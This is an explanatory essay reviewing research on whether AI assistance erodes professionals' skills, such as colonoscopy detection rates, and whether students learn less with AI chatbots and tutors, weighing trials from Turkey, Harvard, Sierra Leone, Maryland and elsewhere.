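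## Do trained people lose skills when AI does part of their work?

A senior lawyer who lets an AI model draft her contracts already has the skill that her juniors may never get. She may put less effort into each contract, draft worse on a morning when the model is down, or still draft worse after several weeks of drafting by hand again. Saving effort is the point of using a tool, and one bad morning may mean only that she is out of the habit, but people tend to call all three "deskilling". Researchers have good evidence that people put in less effort, fairly good evidence that they do worse straight after losing the AI, and very little evidence of lasting loss.

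Even so, in a survey of American health workers, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American.

### Less effort

The evidence on effort is mostly self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI. They also rated whether six kinds of mental activity, from remembering facts to judging quality, took more or less effort than without AI.

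Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the examples, and they generally reported less effort with AI. Those more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. Much of the thinking they described was checking the AI's output. For example, a teacher who had generated a picture for a lesson on hand washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers, so she changed her instructions and tried again. Lee and colleagues concluded that effort was shifting from producing material to checking and combining it, which is close to what Mattarella meant by governing the tools.

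Self-reports help explain why people do or don't bother to think. Participants mentioned time pressure, for instance, and unfamiliar subjects in which they could not improve the AI's answer. But self-reports are a poor measure of thinking that people have stopped doing, since people may not notice its absence. The link with confidence may also arise because people trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway. The survey did not test anyone's ability, so it can't show whether the people who made less effort had become less able.

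Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, tried to measure ability. He surveyed 666 people about their AI use and cognitive offloading, and scored their critical thinking using both self-assessment and performance questions (PsyPost, *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*). Frequent AI users scored lower, and in his statistical analysis offloading accounted for the link. Younger participants depended on AI more and scored lower than older ones, while better-educated participants scored higher however much AI they used.

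As with the studies of GPS, the correlation doesn't show which came first, the heavy use or the weaker ability. Young people may also have used AI more and scored lower for some unrelated reason. The analysis of offloading doesn't settle the matter, because all the measurements describe people at one time. Gerlich's result counts for something, since a finding of no correlation would have been awkward for Mattarella's warning. But it is weak support. (The journal later replaced a table that it had printed twice, and Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, said that his conclusions were unaffected.)

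### Giving adults AI and taking it away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with American adults recruited online. Two were on fractions and one was on reading comprehension, so participants were mostly using abilities they already had, unlike programmers learning something new.

In the first trial, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which the comparison group also did. Participants could skip any problem, and since a wrong answer cost them nothing, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The other two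 trials followed the same plan with fewer practice problems. The results on the final three problems were:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

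The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach that minimum by copying from the AI. In the second and largest trial, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to six points, or 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping also shrank, and could have been due to chance. The second trial therefore confirmed that people solved fewer problems, but not that they gave up more often. Skipping did differ clearly in the reading trial.

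People's results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them, although they had all done about equally well on the opening test.

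Much of the gap could be practice that the AI group missed rather than ability it lost, since people are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The comparison group had warmed up by working on 11 problems unaided, while people who copied answers had not. Motivation may have played a part too. Participants earned the same fee whatever they scored, so those who had just lost access to the AI's answers had little reason to keep trying, whereas a doctor treating a patient has much more.

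Another explanation, from Liu and colleagues, is that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working unaided feels harder than before. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting, much as Storm suspected with internet searches. Liu's team tested people only immediately after removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

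*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available at a cost that the researchers varied at random, then alone again. Overall, their unaided performance improved substantially from the first round to the last, even with AI available in between. But those who used AI did worse in the last round than their results with it had suggested, while those who never asked for it did better than expected.

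### The Polish colonoscopy study

Solving fraction problems for a flat fee is very different from professional work. The best-known evidence about professionals is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

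*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. Once they had it, the centres switched it on or off at random from day to day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software.

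The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years in practice. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After they started, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be slight or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

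Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

The main result compares the later period with the earlier one, and patients could not be randomly assigned between the two, so anything else that changed around the same time could have caused the fall. The random switching only makes AI days comparable with AI-off days within the later period.

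On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of the patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had hurried.

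The result also rests on very few people. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen when a high starting figure is partly luck.

Critics made several of these points when the study came out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the objections, adds that the steady figures for advanced growths are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It also cites an earlier randomised trial that found no benefit from this kind of AI, so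 it would be odd if doctors had come to depend on it.

Two other doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, thought the study might understate the harm. They wrote to the journal that it had mostly left out serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. They also cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on, and suspected that doctors were waiting for the software's markings instead of searching. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed that the effect could be stronger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They said their study generated a hypothesis and called for trials to test it.

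The eye-movement finding makes their hypothesis plausible, but the Polish figures alone can't show whether doctors had stopped searching properly, had different patients or had less time.

### Does the loss last?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres. This measure is simpler than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory analysis.

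The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant in either group.

This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as big as the Polish one. The AI also never improved their results. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would not have come to depend on it.

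Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two studies tested doctors in different situations. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps using AI gets doctors into the habit of waiting for the software, and the habit fades once they stop using it. Their performance would then drop temporarily, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to find an adenoma. The drop would still matter because hospitals are unlikely to remove AI for good. Their doctors are more likely to have an occasional day without it, as the Polish doctors did.

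The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, tested something closer to that over three years at one centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 4,712 patients so that those examined with and without AI were similar. The centre's 53 doctors used both kinds of room, and their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving even without AI.

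This appears to contradict the Polish result more directly than the Norwegian trial does. But doctors also learn from three years of ordinary practice, which could hide a loss due to AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed its findings but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Okumura himself wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling had differed too much in length, population and method to allow definite conclusions.

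The clearest example of lasting loss involves older software that did not use AI. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, published a study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job, Scientific American reports. They might have relearned these tasks quickly, but they could not resume them immediately.

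No study has yet shown that AI causes lasting skill loss among trained people. This would be hard to show so soon, since most offices have had AI models for only about four years. The accountants' experience suggests that a decade of disuse can cause such a loss, while the colonoscopy studies suggest that a few months may do little permanent damage. There is hardly any evidence for the years in between.

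### When a lost skill does no harm

Like drivers with a satnav, professionals may lose some skills they hardly miss. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might be reallocating their skill. With software helping to detect growths, doctors could pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they found. They thought this was unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

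Their argument is sound only if a doctor using AI does at least as well as the doctor did alone. Reactions to the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre include the remark that AI "still spots more cancers overall" and the suggestion that some people might therefore not care about lost skills. The detection rate was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent on the days it was off, but the rate with AI was no higher than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had managed before AI was introduced. The study also counted mainly adenomas and found very few cancers in either period.

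The Japanese data raise a similar doubt. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that doctors working without AI had found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients, against 0.7 per cent with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered that the numbers were small, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference. He thought the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way the study did not measure. He may well be right, but if Henry and East are, doctors who came to rely on the software would be giving up a skill for a tool that makes them worse at finding cancer.

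Whether losing a skill is harmless also depends on how the tool fails. A driver whose satnav goes blank knows she needs a map. But when software misses a growth, the screen looks the same as when there is nothing to find, so only a doctor who is still searching for herself will notice. Always having the tool available doesn't protect against that kind of failure.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Measuring is clearly worthwhile, but the practice may not be enough on its own. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the later period without AI, and if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that unaided work did not prevent it.

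## Do students learn less when they use AI?

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find growths long before they used software that marks them on a screen, but a student who relies on AI may never acquire the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, named after a recent term for this problem, points out that it affects junior staff, whom companies are already hiring less often.

Researchers have run more than a dozen randomised trials of learning with AI, and the results conflict. Students usually learn less when AI does their practice for them, but they often learn more when a teacher has planned what the AI will do. Many students who are offered an AI tutor hardly use it, so it can't help them much.

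### Practising maths with a chatbot

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly 1,000 high school pupils into three groups for maths practice. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers contributed to its instructions, and it offered hints instead of answers. The third used textbooks and other ordinary materials, without AI. All three then took a test without AI.

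KQED reported that during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more problems than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks, those with GPT Base would average about 50.

The pupils without AI did worst on the practice problems but as well as anyone on the test, so a teacher who saw only their practice work would have underestimated them. GPT Tutor's users solved more than twice as many practice problems as those pupils but learned no more, which means its safeguards prevented the harm but did not help pupils learn more than they would have without AI.

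Pupils with GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, according to PsyPost. They also believed they had learned as much as the others. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said students tend to use such tools "as an answer machine".

AI models now make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so pupils today would copy fewer wrong answers, but they could still copy. In the fractions trials described earlier, the assistant had the correct solution to every problem, and the people who mainly asked it for answers still did worse once they no longer had it.

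### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning at work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct version on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

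The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The AI group therefore scored about a quarter lower, though Anthropic gives the figure as 17 per cent, which is the gap in percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

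The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Engineers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this taught them to debug. Anyone who later has to supervise AI-written code will need that skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
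|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | Below 40% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 65% or higher |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or higher |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or higher |

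The two people who asked questions afterwards worked almost the same way as those who let the AI write everything, but they also checked their own understanding. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and solved them on their own. They were also the second-fastest of the six groups, so learning the library added little time.

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant. A curious engineer might ask more questions and also do better on any quiz, so Shen and Tamkin don't claim that asking questions caused the higher scores. The pattern still matches the fractions trials, where asking for hints was also associated with better results.

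An older trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm to learning. Beginners who trained with Codex, an early AI model for writing code, got 1.8 times as much of their code right during training as beginners who trained without it. The two groups then did about equally well without Codex, both immediately and a week later. But the Codex group's training alternated between writing code with Codex and modifying code by hand, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's delegators missed.

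Some learners may also be better at using AI to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for two international contests. The researchers think that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. This study was not a trial, so the successful users may simply have been more talented or more determined.

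### The MIT essay study

The most widely reported study of students and AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. They asked 54 people to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. All of them wore electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltage changes at the scalp.

The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, which is how much the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity of the three groups. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises the other main results: ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, remembered less of what they had written, and still showed effects when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive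 debt".

Some headlines described this as brain damage, but Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to use words such as "damage" or "brain rot". One would expect weaker connectivity during a task if ChatGPT was doing part of it. Taking a lift instead of the stairs also uses the leg muscles less, without injuring them.

Lasting effects would matter more, but there is little evidence for them. Only 18 of the 54 participants returned for the session in which the groups swapped conditions. In that session, the people who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided for the first time in the study, while those who had started without it had already practised three times. Some of the difference may therefore have come from missed practice, as with the fractions.

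In a comment on the paper by Kosmyna's team, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulated the researchers but criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also thought the team had described its procedures in too little detail for others to reproduce the analysis.

The result about memory is the easiest to believe. People have less reason to remember a sentence they didn't compose, just as people in the saved-file experiments remembered less of what was saved on a computer. If a teacher sets an essay to help students learn about its subject, a student who gets ChatGPT to write it has probably missed most of the benefit, and we don't need brain recordings to conclude this.

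### How large is a standard deviation?

Most of the other trials give their results in standard deviations, the measure of spread used in the calculator studies, which lets researchers compare tests with different marking scales. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose 100 students take a test with an average of 60 marks and a standard deviation of 15. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about four marks, which would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 of the 100. A loss of 0.37 standard deviations is between five and six marks, and would leave the same student ahead of about 36.

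Few changes in education raise scores by as much as four marks. In one review of randomised trials in schools, the median improvement was 0.10 standard deviations. Tutoring by a person, one of the most effective methods known, averages about 0.3.

### Lessons built around AI

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard, compares an AI tutor with good teaching in a trial of 194 students on a physics course for life scientists. Half learned one topic at home from the AI tutor while the rest learned it in class, working on problems in groups with experienced instructors. The following week, the two halves swapped methods for a new topic.

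Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor. Their median score on the test after the lesson was 4.5, compared with 3.5 for students taught in class, and they typically spent 49 minutes on the material instead of 60. The estimated advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to between the 77th and 90th percentiles.

That effect is very large and would probably shrink over a whole course. The trial covered two lessons and tested students immediately, so it can't show what they remembered at the end of term. The tutor was also very different from an ordinary chatbot. According to Harvard Gazette (2024), the teaching team wrote instructions for each lesson to make it behave like an experienced instructor.

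*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors that had much less preparation. It randomly assigned people studying for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Neither had seen the final test, so they could not have coached students on its questions.

The trial in Sierra Leone lasted longer and took place in ordinary schools. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports results for 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and then summed up. They also wrote the questions pupils used to start their conversations with Gemini.

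Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect might move a pupil from the 50th percentile to anywhere between the 51st and the 69th. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and give the tests. The firm calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

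Google also converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This is less impressive than it sounds, because by the same conversion pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically learn only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

Stronger pupils benefited most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for one who began one standard deviation below it. Gemini helped the class as a whole but widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. Google suspects that weaker readers and pupils with less computer experience found Gemini harder to use.

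The largest of these trials appeared in November 2026, the month of Mattarella's speech. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own uses of AI. Some built coaches that answered with questions, some had students interview simulated business people, and others offered unlimited practice problems. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to start using the AI immediately or wait a term.

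The researchers compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, then compared the changes in the AI classes with those in the other classes. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the AI classes, enough to move a median student to about the 63rd percentile. The confidence interval, from 0.06 to 0.59, allows for a very small effect or a very large one. Students took the exams under supervision and without AI, so the gain was in unaided performance.

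This is the best evidence so far that AI can help students learn over a full term. But the instructors had volunteered, and they received technical help that most of their colleagues don't get. The researchers also left two classes out of the main analysis because their instructors had barely introduced the AI. This may have made the result look slightly better, although other methods of analysis gave similar figures. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who found that a plain chatbot harmed pupils' learning in Turkey, also worked on this trial.

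### A tutor that pupils ignored

In Tennessee, pupils had an AI tutor that would not give them the answers, and most did not use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools with pupils who were behind in maths. Some year groups spent their daily catch-up sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available for questions. The others had their usual catch-up lessons, often with different maths software.

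The Khan Academy groups gained between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move a middle pupil to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. Many pupils left the catch-up programme as they improved. The researchers estimate that pupils who took part for a full year gained 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a middle pupil to about the 56th percentile.

Khanmigo may have contributed very little even to this gain. Pupils gained about as much per hour of practice as other researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Although 96 per cent of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, the typical pupil used it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

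When pupils did write to Khanmigo, only 14.5 per cent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts. A bare answer can still show that a pupil is following along, since Khanmigo's questions invite one.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not use it detectably more. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way."

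The result suggests that AI may not much change the difference between keen and reluctant pupils. It also counts against the idea that pupils will take any help a machine offers. These pupils could get help with one click and mostly didn't want it, perhaps because this machine would have made them do the work.

### Falling grades in Maryland

The most alarming result of 2026 came from the University of Maryland, and it is also the hardest to interpret. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university asked the education researcher Jing Liu (not the Liu of the fractions trials) to test an AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025.

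*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the AI tutor. Across all the courses they were 0.29 lower, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison. The drop in grades appeared more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for the others.

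Yet only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and roughly 40 per cent of those used it only once. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argued that so little use could hardly have caused such large effects. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. A fall that large would move a median student to about the 3rd percentile.

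If the fall was real, something else must therefore explain much of it. Students may have taken the assistant's presence as a sign that AI was welcome, and so used ChatGPT more. The researchers do say that people should interpret the results in light of the wider AI environment. Alternatively, the 15 instructors with the assistant may have happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online activities than the other 15. With so few instructors, the two groups can differ considerably by chance.

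The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for feedback on their own work. The trial is reasonable evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website won't raise grades by itself, but it only weakly supports the claim that using the chatbot lowered them.

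### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | How students used AI | Change, in standard deviations | A middle student moves to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* | A tutor designed by the course team, in place of a class | +0.73 to +1.3 | 77th to 90th percentile |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by their own instructors | +0.32 | 63rd percentile |
| Google | Maths lessons that teachers led | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
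| Oreopoulos and Low | An optional tutor during maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd to 53rd percentile |
| Liu and colleagues | An optional assistant on the course website | −0.37 | 36th percentile |
| Shen and Tamkin | An assistant that could write the code for them | −0.74 | 23rd percentile |

These trials used different tests, durations and comparison groups, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The Harvard and programming trials tested people within minutes of a short task, when effects tend to be largest.

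Studies disagree partly because some AI tools give answers and others give hints. The Turkish trial tested this difference most directly. Its two chatbots used the same underlying model, and only the one that gave answers harmed learning. In Sierra Leone, only about 2 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, while 76 per cent contained guiding questions. Pupils there also rarely tried to get answers out of it.

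But restricting AI doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students material to study for an exam, and paid them for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read alone first. The payment gave students a good reason to use the tutor to understand the material, and a restriction that helps pupils who would otherwise copy answers may only hinder students who use AI this way.

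The problems an AI chooses can affect how much students learn, as can the answers it gives. In an after-school course where every student had an AI tutor, half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while the AI adjusted the difficulty for the rest. Students whose problems were adjusted did better on the final exam, according to The Hechinger Report. An AI that keeps choosing problems a student can only just solve makes her work harder, which is roughly the opposite of what Mattarella feared.

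Students made clear gains in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, and in the 19-university trial, where teachers designed the tools. Teachers can set the task, notice who is copying and make pupils explain their answers to the class. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also found the most promising results when the AI was part of a routine that required pupils to get several problems right in a row. It concluded that the AI's value depends on structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn.

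Students may learn less even when a teacher is involved, because teachers can offload their own work to AI too. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on a trial in which AI helped with the teaching. The trial found that this could undermine learning, and students described the AI-assisted classes as less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. The effect on students may therefore depend on whether teachers use AI to do more for their classes or to do less.

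Low use explains why some trials found almost no effect. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils who had to work on it alone never used it, even with time set aside, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a person sit with pupils raised the average by only one to four minutes. In a trial in Sierra Leone, where Gemini was part of the lesson, 69 per cent of pupils used it for at least 12 hours.

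Simply comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem. Barshay reported that Arizona pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test, in the style of a state-wide exam, than similar pupils who solved fewer. Goblins may have helped them, but more motivated pupils may also have practised more and done better anyway.

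It also matters whether the test rules out AI use. After their trial had begun, Li and colleagues decided to leave out ten classes whose exams did not reliably do so. That was sensible, since the Turkish pupils' practice scores show how misleading AI-assisted results can be. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated finding that AI often improves performance on the task at hand but leaves later unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how people use it.

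Perhaps the most useful way to compare these trials is by what the AI replaced. At Harvard and in Sierra Leone, it took over part of a lesson, and the students still had to think about the problems. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base replaced the pupils' own attempts, from which they would have learned. This difference also explains why the same technology can work well for teaching but badly as a study aid.

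Outside a trial, students choose for themselves which of these to do. The students in the Maryland and 19-university control groups could all use ChatGPT at home, so both trials tested whether an official tool improved on what students were already doing, not whether students learn more with AI than without it. A gain of 0.32 standard deviations over a control group therefore doesn't rule out that students have learned less, on average, since ChatGPT appeared.

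There is some evidence that they do. *PAUSE* summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The pandemic and other changes over those ten years could also have affected the results, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial would be. But the analysis covers students who were free to use AI as they liked, over years instead of weeks.

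## Does governing AI take more human ability?

Mattarella said that the new tools call for greater ability, preparation and intellectual strength in the people who govern them, but he did not say greater than what. He may have meant greater than people would need to do the work themselves. That claim is harder to dismiss if governing a tool includes noticing when its answer is wrong. Otherwise it seems wrong, because people usually adopt a tool to make a job easier.

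### A tenant, a radiologist and a parliament

People can govern AI in three different ways. A tenant who asks an AI model whether her landlord may keep her deposit governs it by checking the answer. A radiologist governs an AI system by supervising it across thousands of scans and signing the reports. A parliament governs AI by deciding how companies may build it and where people may use it.

The tenant has the easiest job. She has one answer to check, and she can look up the law or ring an advice line. Without the model she might have had no answer at all. She needs some scepticism, but probably no more ability than before, and as models improve she risks less by believing them. The radiologist has to find a few mistakes among many sound reports, and patients suffer for those she misses. Members of parliament rarely see individual answers. They have to understand what AI is doing to hospitals,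 schools and jobs, and then choose between conflicting aims. Most of the research concerns people in the radiologist's position.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation demands more of people comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. She observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and must watch for failures and take over when one happens.

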